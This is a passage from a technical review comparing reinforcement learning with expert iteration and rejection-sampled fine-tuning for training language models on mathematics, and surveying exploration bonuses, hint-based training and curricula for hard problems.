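Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) found the reverse ranking in *Echo Chamber*. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on open mathematical data, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. The data included TinyGSM, 12.3 million school maths problems with short Python solutions written by GPT-3.5. One of the smaller models, whose pretraining included eight passes through TinyGSM, reached 60% on GSM8K with PPO but was still below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration.

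Expert iteration fell behind PPO despite using more samples. With roughly 7,000 training questions, three rounds of expert iteration at 64 answers per question come to about 1.3 million samples, while ten passes of PPO at eight answers per question come to about 560,000. The learning rate for expert iteration was also reasonable, since the alternatives improved the first round by only one or two points.

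Zhao and colleagues suspect that the cause was fine-tuning the original base model again in every round, which limits how far the policy can move. That can't be the whole explanation, because Havrilla and colleagues restarted in the same way and found it essential for their best results. Several other differences could matter:

- The Llama-2 models without human solutions had to learn how to set out an answer, which imitation teaches quickly. Expert iteration gained them 26 and 37 points, but only 7 and 5 points after human solutions. The small models had seen millions of worked answers in pretraining, so they had less of this easy gain left.
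- The Llama-2 experiments held PPO back more. Their penalty for drifting from the starting model was 0.05, fifty times the usual setting in *Echo Chamber*.
- Havrilla and colleagues pooled the correct answers from all rounds and continued until accuracy levelled off. Zhao and colleagues built a new training set in each round and stopped after three.
- A model with 150 million parameters probably finds fewer distinct solutions to imitate. Even between the two Llama-2 models, the larger one's answers were clearly more varied.

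Neither study varied these factors one at a time. The first two seem the most likely to help explain the reversal, because they affect how much each method could gain.

Expert iteration was less accurate than PPO, but Zhao and colleagues suggest that its slower shift towards one style of solution could help to preserve variety. When pretraining mixed three styles, PPO moved almost entirely to one of them within its first pass through the questions, and the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell slightly by the end of training. Expert iteration moved towards the favoured style much more slowly.

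### Sampling as often as RL does

Xiong and colleagues' version of RAFT removes one of these differences, because it kept training the current model and sampled new answers as often as GRPO did. Each iteration used 1,024 problems, with four answers per problem. They trained on Numina-Math, which has about 860,000 problems, and averaged the scores over three mathematics benchmarks, with sixteen answers per problem.

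| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT with importance sampling and clipping | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE, with rewards of 1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| REINFORCE, skipping all-correct and all-wrong groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

GRPO beat the better version of RAFT by only 0.2 and 0.8 points. That version learned faster than GRPO for about the first hundred iterations and then slowed as its answers became less varied. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, kept the Llama model's answers more varied and improved its later results.

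Xiong and colleagues then looked for the source of GRPO's advantage over plain REINFORCE. With rewards of 1 and −1 and no baseline, REINFORCE updates the model even when every answer in a group is wrong. GRPO automatically skips these groups, as well as those in which every answer is correct. Skipping the all-wrong groups in REINFORCE gave the largest improvement of any single change, while skipping the all-correct ones helped little.

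The trouble with all-wrong groups must be noise, since on average they push in the right direction. Making wrong answers less likely leaves more probability for correct ones. For groups of $G$ answers with success rate $p$, all-wrong groups contribute a share of

$$\tfrac12(1-p)^{G-1}$$

of the expected gradient, which is about 49% for $G=4$ and $p=0.01$. But each such update only moves probability away from four particular wrong answers, and in a real network that probability can go almost anywhere.

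Another of their results does not fit this account. Subtracting the group's average reward also gives every answer in an all-wrong group a weight of zero, so it should have helped about as much as skipping those groups. In their experiment, however, it did not improve the reward, and the policy drifted further from its starting point. The treatment of mixed groups must matter too, so I would not attribute all of GRPO's advantage to the discarded groups.

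The finding also concerns average reward, so the effect on discovery may differ. In the overtraining experiment described earlier, updating only on groups in which every answer was wrong raised pass@256 above the base model's. Training the model away from its familiar mistakes may help keep unusual answers available, even if it is a poor way to improve reliability.

### Training without failures in very small models

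Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, removed parts of GRPO one at a time and compared the results with RAFT. They trained three small instruction-tuned models on 1,800 GSM8K problems, with eight answers per problem. These are the scores on the GSM8K test set:

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
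| None | 41.5 | 37.9 | 61.1 |
| RAFT | 14.1 | 41.8 | 67.0 |
| GRPO, above-average answers only | 35.6 | 41.3 | 70.6 |
| GRPO | 50.9 | 43.0 | 71.0 |
| GRPO without clipping | 53.1 | 43.3 | 72.7 |

Under both methods that ignore failures, the smallest model's answers shrank to almost nothing and its reward collapsed within 20 steps. Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is indispensable, but the two larger models improved without it, and RAFT finished within about four points of GRPO on both.

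The collapse may also have a simpler cause. The reward was 1 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right format, and this version of RAFT trained on the highest-scoring of eight answers to each problem. When all eight were wrong, it trained on a wrong answer in the right format. A weak model would often have been trained on such answers, which would have made it more likely to get all eight wrong again. Rejection-sampled fine-tuning as this report describes it would have discarded these wrong answers.

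### One round, three rounds, hundreds of rounds

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) comes closest to a fair comparison. It fixed its hypotheses before training Qwen3-4B-Base on an artificial counting task, with the same prompts and verifier for both methods. With equal numbers of rollouts, GRPO beat rejection-sampled fine-tuning by 8.4 points on easy prompts and 9.2 on prompts of mixed difficulty. On a curated set of prompts, it led by 10.9 points.

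Better data closed little of the gap. Prompts of mixed difficulty improved the fine-tuned model by 3.7 points. With the curated prompts, the model scored 2.7 points lower than with the full mixed set, although the experimenters had expected curation to help. Repeating the loop for three rounds closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. The experiment used one task, one model and three random seeds per method, so the exact figures may not hold for other problems.

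Together with the earlier results, this suggests that how often the model samples new answers matters a great deal. GRPO led a single round of fine-tuning by about eleven points and three rounds by about eight, but it led the better version of RAFT, which sampled new answers in every iteration, by a point or less. These figures are only suggestive because they come from different tasks and models, and the Llama-2 results are an exception, since two to five rounds were enough to match PPO. Still, the pattern makes sense, because successful answers sampled from the base model show what that model does well, and after a few hundred updates the policy has different weaknesses that only new samples reveal.

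### When the answers come from another model

Some studies compare RL with supervised fine-tuning on answers that another model wrote. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) states a common view of this contrast in its title. But if the answers come from a stronger teacher, any expansion may be knowledge transferred from that teacher. This applies to the model that Yue and colleagues tested, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so its gains are not evidence that a model can expand its abilities by training on its own answers.

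Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, matched the amount of data with unusual care, but they also used other models' answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the DAPO mathematics problems, either with GRPO or by fine-tuning on solutions. The solutions came from either the larger Qwen3-14B or the model trained with GRPO. With one correct solution per problem, fine-tuning did about as well as RL in mathematics but worse on twelve other kinds of reasoning task.

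The gap on those other tasks nearly closed when the fine-tuning set contained as many correct answers as were used in RL, about 39,000. It closed completely when the researchers added 98,000 wrong answers to match RL's total. They suggest that wrong answers often contain correct intermediate steps. Fine-tuning on a mixture of 90% answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger model did better than RL.

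This shows that fine-tuning can transfer behaviours learned through RL, as Sheng and colleagues also found, but most of the data required running RL first. It does not show that sampling from the base model and filtering the outputs could have produced the same answers.

Hou and colleagues also had a language model label the solution methods in the training data, and found 138, most of them uncommon. With more answers per problem, the data covered more of the uncommon methods, and the fine-tuned models used those methods more often on other tasks. A trainer who keeps only one correct answer per problem will therefore miss many useful alternatives.

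They also prove that, in a very simple network, RL learns all correct answers equally well. This is compatible with the result of Bu and colleagues that rare correct answers disappear, because in the simple network every correct answer to a question is equally likely before training, so none is rare.

### A theorem on filtering and exploration

The experiments do not settle whether RL has any advantage in principle when good answers are rare. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) proves that it can have one, under conditions that ordinary GRPO does not meet.

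Their setting has no external verifier. The reward for an answer is its log-probability under the base model, so the best answer $y^\star(x)$ to a prompt $x$ is the one that the base model gives with the highest probability. Finding it can still be hard, because an answer can be the most likely of all and yet be very rare, and choosing the most likely token at each step may not lead to it. The coverage coefficient here is

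$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

the number of samples needed, on average, to draw the best answer once.

The filtering method draws $N$ answers to each of $n$ prompts, keeps the most likely one for each prompt and fine-tunes on those. The aim is a policy that gives the best answer with probability at least $1-\delta$ on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. If the network can represent the distribution of the kept answers, then for a fixed $\delta$ and a fixed small chance of failure the method needs about

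$$nN\approx \frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, up to a constant, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could produce. Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound. On the hardest problems, any method that draws a fixed number of answers per prompt from the base model needs at least this many samples, apart from logarithmic factors. Filtering is optimal in that sense. (A version that draws more answers for difficult prompts can replace $\varepsilon^2$ with $\varepsilon$.)

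The online method is a modified form of XPO. It samples from both its current policy and the base model, and its objective includes a bonus for exploration. The bound on the number of samples it needs depends on how hard the set of possible policies is to explore, and does not include $C_{\text{cov}}$. The guarantee requires the best answer to be more likely than the runner-up by a fixed factor.

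Exploration can avoid the large number of samples that poor coverage would otherwise require. For example, suppose an answer consists of 50 independent yes-or-no choices, and the base model picks the better option for each one 60% of the time. The best answer then has a probability of $0.6^{50}\approx 8\times10^{-12}$, so a sampler would need about 120 billion attempts to draw it once. The log-probability of an answer is a sum of 50 contributions, one for each choice. An algorithm that uses this structure can calculate every contribution from 51 suitably varied answers and their log-probabilities, then construct the best answer without ever sampling it. Filtering discards this information because it keeps only the best answer in each batch.

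### Why GRPO does not inherit the advantage

GRPO also samples from its current policy, but it has no exploration bonus. It reinforces answers that happen to earn reward and never chooses an answer because of what the result would reveal. Huang and colleagues also analyse a simpler RL method that has no bonus and learns from pairs of answers drawn from the base model, and their guarantee for it still depends on coverage. So the advantage comes from deliberate exploration, and using RL is not enough to get it.

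The reward matters as much as the bonus. In the example, the log-probability of even a bad answer gives some information about the best one. A verifier that accepts only the best answer would return 0 for all 51 test answers and reveal almost nothing about the 50 choices. This is essentially the hidden-answer problem that Foster and colleagues used for their lower bound, which is why the two theorems do not conflict. The guarantee for XPO also covers only the number of samples and probability queries, not the computation needed to choose each new policy, which could be enormous for a real language model. Huang and colleagues trained models only with the filtering method, so they did not test whether the exploring method works in practice.

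### What average accuracy can't tell us about discovery

The comparisons give reasonable evidence that RL usually ends with higher average accuracy and that frequent sampling removes most of its lead, but very little evidence about which method finds more new solutions. A method that learns to solve five previously unsolved problems in a benchmark of 500, each half the time, raises its average accuracy by only half a point. A lead of ten points can come entirely from problems that both models could already solve.

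Of these studies, only the one by Havrilla and colleagues reports results for both methods when the model gets many attempts at each problem, and neither method is consistently better. With the smaller Llama-2 model, expert iteration solved 3 percentage points more problems than PPO within 96 attempts when the model had first been trained on human solutions, and 5 points fewer when it had not. Even these figures are averages, so they can hide individual discoveries.

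Most of the experiments also gave the models little chance to discover anything. At 1,024 problems per iteration, Xiong and colleagues would need about 840 iterations to go through Numina-Math once, so for the first few hundred iterations a model gets only four attempts at each problem it is given. If its success rate on a problem is 1 in 1,000, it has a 0.4% chance of solving it in four attempts, compared with 9% in the 96 attempts of one round of expert iteration.

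Over a longer run, GRPO could return to the problem 24 times, using the same 96 attempts in total. By the later visits, practice on other problems might have made success more likely, whereas expert iteration has to finish a whole round before it benefits from what it has learned. However, expert iteration can keep a rare success and train on it many times. None of these studies tested which advantage matters more. That would require taking problems that the base model fails in thousands of attempts, giving both methods the same number of rollouts, and counting the problems that each one learns to solve.

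## Ways to make a model explore: rewards for variety and partial solutions

GRPO and rejection-sampled fine-tuning both rely on the policy producing a first correct answer by chance. Researchers have tried to reduce this reliance in two ways. Some add a reward for unusual answers. Others keep the reward the same and change where the rollout starts, by putting a hint or part of a solution into the prompt. Rewards for variety mostly help with problems that the model already solves occasionally. Hints can help with harder problems, but only if somebody has already solved them.

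### Rewarding randomness token by token

The simplest bonus rewards the policy for being undecided about its next token. The entropy of the next-token distribution at position $t$ is

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the model is certain and largest when all tokens are equally likely. A choice between two tokens at 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33, and an even choice has 0.69. Training then maximises

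$$J(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t\Big],$$

where $T$ is the length of the answer and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. The extra term moves probability from the favourite tokens to their alternatives, so later rollouts differ more from each other.

The bonus rewards useless variety as well as useful variety. The model can get as much for splitting its probability between "so" and "hence" as for splitting it between two methods of proof. Randomness also adds up over a long answer. If a solution has 1,000 tokens that all have to be right, and the model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it succeeds in 37% of attempts. At 99.5% per token, it succeeds in fewer than 1%. Real answers can tolerate more randomness, because many tokens have harmless substitutes, but the bonus still has to be small.

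An entropy bonus can work well on ordinary training problems. In *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 7,500 problems from MATH. Adding the bonus to GRPO raised pass@1 on the 2025 AIME from 10.0% to 16.1% and pass@16 from 32.5% to 41.5%. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, pass@1 did not change and pass@16 rose by only about two points.

### Rewarding rare proofs

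A bonus can also apply to whole answers. He, Fried and Welleck (2025) tested one in *Rewarding the Unlikely* on Lean proofs, where a rare answer that passes the verifier can't be a lucky guess. They first trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, an open model for writing Lean proofs, with ordinary GRPO. The trained model proved more theorems than the original when given up to 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given several hundred.

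To find out why, they ranked the 32 proofs sampled for each theorem by their probability under the original model, and checked which of the correct ones had become more probable after training. Training usually raised the probability of the correct proofs that were already most probable, but almost never raised that of the least probable ones. This agrees with the earlier softmax example, in which the common answer A gains faster than the rare answer B for the same reward.

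The neglected proofs are the ones that matter when the model gets many attempts, because pass@512 is already almost 100% for theorems it often proves. If the model proves a theorem once in 512 attempts on average, an update that makes every correct proof 20% more probable raises pass@512 from 63% to 70%.

The remedy is to reduce the reward for probable proofs. With $R$ for the verifier's reward of 1 or 0, $G$ for the group size and $\text{rank}(y_i)$ running from 1 for the most probable rollout in the group to $G$ for the least probable, the new reward is

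$$r_i=R(x,y_i)\left(1-\beta\,\frac{G-\text{rank}(y_i)}{G}\right).$$

He and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25. In a group of 32 rollouts, a correct proof gets a reward of 0.76 if it is the most probable rollout and 1 if it is the least probable, while a failed proof still gets 0. If those two are the only correct proofs in the group, their advantages are 0.70 and 0.95. On a theorem that the model nearly always proves, the most probable proof can get a slightly negative advantage. For example, if 30 of the 32 proofs are correct and the two failures are the least probable, the average reward is 0.82, which is higher than the most probable proof's 0.76.

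They found that taking two updates on each batch instead of one also helps. The first update pushes the common proofs up to the clipping limit, where they stop contributing, so the second acts mostly on the rare ones. Each extra update added about 70 seconds to a step that otherwise took about 190.

Each run went once through 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each:

| Training | Theorems proved |
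|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO with two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| GRPO with the reward for rare proofs | 8,023 |
| GRPO with both | 8,065 |

(The last three runs also had a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. On its own, that penalty kept performance at many attempts from falling but did not raise it much.)

With the combined method, the number of different proofs per step fell at first and then recovered, whereas in the other runs it kept falling. The gain in theorems proved was more modest, at 358 more than the untrained model, or 3.7% of the set. On 200 similar theorems kept for testing, the untrained model gained 4.8 points when it had 128 attempts instead of 32. It could therefore probably have proved most of the 358 with a few times more attempts. The training theorems also came from a set that another system had already proved in a search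 that used a lot of compute, so none was known to be out of reach.

After a larger run, the model proved 88.8% of the test theorems within 128 attempts, up from 83.1% before training. On miniF2F, a standard benchmark of competition problems in Lean, its score rose only from 49.2% to 50.6%.

### Rewarding one success in k attempts

Another approach is to train for pass@k directly. If one rollout succeeds with probability $p$, the gradient of the new objective is

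$$\nabla_\theta\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=k\,(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,p.$$

This is the ordinary policy gradient with a different weight for each problem. With $k=8$, a problem that the model solves half the time has a weight of 0.06, and one that it solves 1% of the time has a weight of 7.5. Training therefore gives little weight to a problem once the model solves it fairly often, so a common solution has less time to crowd out a rare one. But the weight never exceeds $k$, so it helps little when the success rate is one in a million, and a group with no success still gives no gradient.

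Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, describe a rollout's weight as its expected improvement over $k-1$ others. When rewards are 1 or 0, the weight of a correct rollout is the chance that the others all fail. The weight is never negative, so the gradient estimate is noisy without a further baseline. Subtracting a suitable baseline reduced the variance of the gradient by 77% on average for a small Llama model, and raised pass@256 by 2.4% for that model and by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

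### Rewarding novelty inside the model

It would be better to reward answers for using different ideas than for being improbable or using different words. For tasks with few possible outcomes, a trainer can count how often each final answer has come up and give a bonus to rare ones. On the primes problem, a policy that keeps answering 78 would then earn a bonus for trying another number. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* points out that this doesn't work when the set of outcomes is large. It also doesn't work for proofs in Lean, which have no final answer to count.

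That paper instead measures novelty with the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it reads each token. Averaging the last layer's hidden states over an answer gives a feature vector $h_i$ for the whole answer. For a group of $G$ answers, the reward becomes

$$r_i+\beta\,h_i^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h_i,\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{j=1}^{G}h_jh_j^{\top},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse well behaved and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The matrix $\Sigma$ records which directions the group already covers, and an answer that points in a little-used direction gets a large bonus. Suppose seven of eight answers have the same feature vector, of length 1, and the eighth is perpendicular to them. With $\lambda=1$, the seven get $1/8$ each and the eighth gets $1/2$. (In practice, the researchers first subtract the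 group's average and compress the vectors.)

They tested the measure without any training, by using it to choose which answers from a pool of several thousand to send to the verifier. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this improved verifier efficiency by more than 50% on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. The model still has to write the whole pool, so the method is useful mainly when checking answers takes a lot of time or compute. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the method made no difference or made results worse, presumably because that model's hidden states contain less information about what an answer means.

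The researchers then used the bonus to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On the 2024 AIME, the resulting model solved as many problems in 80 attempts as a model trained with GRPO did in 256. With many attempts, ordinary GRPO did worse than the base model, and the bonus removed this loss. This is good evidence that the bonus preserved variety but weaker evidence of discovery, because the results are averages and do not show whether the trained model solved problems that the base model had failed.

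The researchers gave no novelty bonus when every rollout in a group had failed, which limits how much the method can help with hard problems. They left it out because including it made results worse. In such a group, only novelty would be rewarded, and most novel answers are bad. Similarly, in the earlier selection experiment, choosing for novelty did not help when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, probably because incoherent answers also look novel.

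Liang and colleagues compare answers by the direction in which each would change the model's last layer, and multiply each answer's reward by a factor that grows with its difference from the others. This did better than the entropy bonus, reaching 20.1% at pass@1 and 45.0% at pass@16 on the 2025 AIME. Wrong answers start from a reward of −1, so those that differ more from the rest receive a larger penalty. If every answer in a group is wrong, the most typical mistake therefore receives the smallest penalty, unless the trainer skips such groups.

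### The same ideas on problems that failed 128 times

Of these bonuses, only the entropy bonus is designed to act on a group with no successful attempts. Qu and colleagues tested several of the bonuses on 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts at each.

Adding an entropy bonus and a penalty for drift did not make more of the problems solvable than plain RL did. Early in training, the entropy grew out of control and the model never recovered. This probably happened because, when almost every group fails, the reward provides no gradient to oppose the push towards randomness.

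Raising the upper clipping limit had helped Xiong and colleagues' Llama model on ordinary problems, but here it did no better than the entropy bonus and also increased entropy. Qu and colleagues explain that a single update can't make the model reproduce a rare solution. The update raises the probability of a few of the solution's tokens, often ones such as "Wait" or "maybe" that mark a change of direction, and makes the model's usual choices less likely. Over many updates, the model becomes increasingly random without learning the solution.

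Training for pass@k made results worse, especially at larger values of $k$. Qu and colleagues blame both the missing gradient when every rollout fails and the way this objective distributes the reward. In their version with $k=4$, when one rollout in a group of eight succeeds, it receives a reward of 0.5 and each failure receives 0.21, so the gap between right and wrong narrows from 1 to 0.29.

These results are consistent with the gains on ordinary problems, where the model already produces some correct answers and a bonus only has to keep them from disappearing.

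### How easy problems get in the way

Mixing in easier problems can limit how well a model learns to solve hard ones, even though skills might be expected to carry over. When Qu and colleagues added 256 problems that the model solved about 30% of the time, performance on the hard problems improved faster at first, then levelled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved. Adding problems with a success rate of about 60% gave even worse results.

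They attribute this to interference. When one set of parameters is trained on many problems, the updates mostly favour the problems that already earn rewards. In groups of eight attempts, a problem with a 30% success rate provides a training signal 94% of the time. The hard problems, with an average success rate of 0.57%, do so less than 5% of the time. Nearly all updates therefore come from the easy problems, and some of them make the model less likely to solve the hard ones.

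The effect was clearer in an experiment with just one easy and one hard problem. An unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one, while a closely related one did much less harm, though the paper is inconsistent about whether it helped. This may explain why easier examples worked in the study of zero rewards described earlier, where they came from the same controlled task as the hard ones.

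With 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, the hard ones make up only a fifth of the prompts, so they probably get fewer attempts. This may explain part of the loss, but fewer attempts alone should slow learning rather than make it level off early.

### Starting from part of a solution

Qu and colleagues therefore changed the starting point. Their method, POPE (privileged on-policy exploration), puts the opening of a known solution into the prompt and tells the model to study it and continue from where it stops. Salimans and Chen applied the same principle to Montezuma's Revenge by starting the agent partway through a demonstration. Unlike their method, POPE doesn't move the starting point back during training. The model also reads the opening as part of its instructions rather than as the start of its own answer.

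For each problem, the researchers cut the solution at evenly spaced points and keep the shortest opening that lets the base model succeed at least once. A longer opening would earn more reward but leave the model less to learn. If no opening works, they use a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. Training then uses equal numbers of guided and unguided versions of the problems. The optimiser reinforces only the text the model writes, not the solution text it is given.

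The table shows scores without any guidance. The last two columns are for the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which was not in the training set.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT, pass@1 | HMMT, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% | 53.0% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% | 63.8% |
| Hard, guided and unguided (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
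| Hard, plus 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% | 60.1% |
| POPE, plus 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% | 70.4% |
| Fine-tuning on full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% | 48.1% |
| Fine-tuning on openings with the model's own correct endings | 5.1% | 24.5% | 30.1% | 50.9% |

Guidance helped most when the mixture contained many easy problems, raising pass@1 on the hard problems from 2.2% to 14.0%. Imitating the solutions worked much worse than plain RL, and fine-tuning on full solutions lowered the HMMT scores. People write solutions in a style very different from the model's reasoning, and copying them disrupted that reasoning. The method in the last row, a form of rejection-sampled fine-tuning with hints, also did worse than plain RL.

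Plain RL accounts for 25 of the 35 points that POPE gained at pass@16, which is surprising for problems that supposedly offered no successes to learn from. The first row suggests why. A problem with a 0.57% success rate has a 48% chance of failing all 128 attempts, so the model could probably already solve many of the "hard" problems occasionally. Guidance added the other 10 points or so, about 25 of the 256 problems, and these are the most likely to be discoveries.

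The hard problems in the table are also the training problems, so a model that has often reached the right answer with help might later remember it without being able to derive it. Memory is unlikely to explain everything, since POPE beat plain RL by 6.8 points at pass@1 on HMMT. On the 2025 AIME, which is easier, the lead was 3.5 points, and it almost vanished when both methods also trained on 1,000 easy problems.

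### Why a skill learned with a hint can carry over

Qu and colleagues explain why guided training can still help after the guidance is removed. They split the task into reaching a promising point in the solution and finishing from there. Without guidance, the model has to do both before it earns any reward, so it can't find out which points are promising. Guided rollouts start from a promising point and teach the model how to finish. Afterwards, the model only has to get near such a point by itself.

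If a model finds the opening idea once in 1,000 attempts and then finishes correctly 5% of the time, its success rate is 1 in 20,000. If guided training raises the 5% to 80%, the success rate becomes 1 in 1,250, which is sixteen times better but still too low for most groups of eight attempts to contain a success. To be enough, guidance must also make the model more likely to find the opening idea.

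This can happen because models that reason at length often restate what they have been given, check it and go back to earlier steps, rather than simply continuing from the hint. When a guided rollout restates the opening idea in the model's own words and then succeeds, the update makes those words more probable. The model could use the same words when answering the problem without guidance, so some of the gain carries over to unguided answers.

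To test this explanation, the researchers changed the instruction to tell the model to use the partial solution without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it. The model then solved more of the guided problems but did worse on the unguided versions, as the explanation predicts, because the new instruction makes guided answers less like unguided ones.

In one example, the problem asked for the best upper bound on a sum of fractions, and the hint began by trying a geometric sequence. After training with the normal instruction, the hint's general approach of looking for extreme cases carried over to the model's unguided answer, but the geometric sequence did not. After training with the modified instruction, neither carried over.

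Transfer can also fail. In Shan Yang's small experiment, described earlier, models followed a supplied setup during training but did no better on new problems without it. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) treats reliance on hints as a general risk of methods that provide information in training and withdraw it in use. Its method learns a vector that reproduces a hint's effect when added to the model's internal activations, and keeps adding that vector after training.

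### Hints that the model writes itself

A fixed opening may be too weak for a problem at the start of training and unnecessary later. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAGE, a method in which the model writes its own hints by condensing a reference solution into a short plan. The model first attempts each problem without a hint. If every attempt in the group fails, it tries again with the plan in the prompt. The hints have up to three levels of detail.

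The best hint lets the model succeed about half the time, because a group of eight attempts then has a 99% chance of containing both successes and failures. The right level of detail changes as the model improves, so the model rewrites the hints throughout training. In one test on very hard prompts, hints written during training worked better than hints fixed in advance, even when each prompt had ten fixed hints and the trainer used a different one at each step.

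The hint must also be included when the model is updated, so SAGE reinforces each answer as a response to the problem and the hint together. When Liao and colleagues trained on the same kind of rollouts as if there had been no hint, average accuracy was 56.5% rather than 59.2%. An answer that is likely with the hint can be very unlikely without it, and pushing the model towards such an answer makes training unstable.

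Across six mathematics benchmarks, SAGE beat GRPO by 2.0 points with Llama-3.2-3B, 1.2 with Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3 with Qwen3-4B. On the Qwen2.5 model, SAGE took 2.3 times as long to train as GRPO, and it was not compared with GRPO given the same extra time. A faster version, which sets the level of detail from the previous pass through the data, took 1.2 times as long as GRPO and kept about two thirds of the gain on that model.

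For the Llama model, the share of prompts that never produced a correct rollout during training was 40.2% with GRPO and 30.0% with SAGE. SAGE's rollouts include those with hints, so some of the additional successes needed help. For Qwen3-4B, the share was only 1.3% with GRPO and 1.0% with SAGE. Hints could therefore make very few additional prompts solvable, and the gain in accuracy must have come mostly from something else.

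*Off-Context GRPO* (2026) shows the same trade-off between help and learning. It reveals more of the reference solution at each level, and at the last level the model sees all of it and only has to verify it.

### A teacher for a few dozen problems

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) give the model complete solutions to only a few problems. Their boundary-aware curriculum has three rounds. In each round, the model first attempts every training problem up to 256 times, and the problems are sorted by how many attempts it needs to solve them. A teacher model then writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems, some that took more than 32 attempts and some that the model never solved. After fine-tuning on these solutions, the model trains with GRPO on problems hard enough to be useful but not so hard that most groups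 of attempts fail.

Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Cai and colleagues also followed individual problems, which few other studies do. Counting each model separately, the base models had failed 538 test problems in 256 attempts at each, and the trained models solved 226 of them. The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so the trained models must also have failed 38 problems that their base models had solved.

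The base models' scores are suspiciously low, which casts doubt on what would otherwise be the strongest results in this area. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solves 49.8% of MATH-500 with one attempt in this study and 75.7% in Liao and colleagues' tests. A DeepSeek model made specifically for reasoning scores 15.2%. Scores this low suggest that many answers ran out of tokens or had the wrong format, and a few dozen tidy solutions from a teacher could correct that without teaching any new mathematics. The single-attempt scores may also be unreliable. For one model after training, the main results give 63.9% on MATH-500 for one attempt, but the full curve gives 46.1% for one attempt and 63.9% for two.

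Even if the gains are real, their cause is uncertain, because no run used the curriculum without the teacher or the teacher's solutions without the curriculum. The training set also contained few problems at the boundary. The three models with published counts had each failed all 256 attempts on only 3–6% of the 1,948 problems.

### Who supplied the missing information

All these methods need problems and a verifier. They differ in what else they need.

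| Method | Additional information | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses for entropy, rare proofs, pass@k or novelty | none | – |
| POPE | the opening of a solution | people, or Gemini 2.5 Pro for some problems |
| Self-written hints | a full reference solution, which the model condenses | the training set, which also includes reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 |
| Boundary-aware curriculum | 20–43 full solutions per round | a teacher model |

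Only the bonuses need no human annotation, meaning here that nobody writes solutions for the training stage. POPE comes close in practice, because most mathematics datasets already include solutions and a rough one may be enough. One human solution that Qu and colleagues print asserts its main steps without proving them. People still had to write these solutions, however. "Self-written" is a misleading name for SAGE's hints, since the model only summarises ideas from the reference solution.

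A teacher model removes the need for people to write solutions, but the behaviour it teaches is new only to the student. A laboratory could use a teacher to bring a small model closer to a large one, but not to extend what its strongest model can do, unless another model can solve problems that the strongest one can't. The same limit applies to openings and hints, which exist only for problems that a person or a model has already solved.

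## Formal mathematics: reaching hard theorems through easier ones

In formal mathematics, theorem statements without proofs, some easy and some hard, are easier to supply than solutions or hints. A prover (a model that writes formal proofs) can prove the easy ones, train on those proofs and try the rest again. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) tested this form of expert iteration at OpenAI in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*. Their 774-million-parameter model is long out of date as a prover, but the experiment is still informative because a second run did the same searches without retraining.

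### Searching for a proof

After each tactic, Lean returns the goals that remain, so the model can write a proof one tactic at a time. A search program keeps a list of the proof states reached so far. It picks the most promising one, samples eight tactics for it from the model and has Lean run them. Tactics that work add new states to the list. The search ends when a state has no goals left, or after 512 of these steps, which is up to 4,096 tactics.

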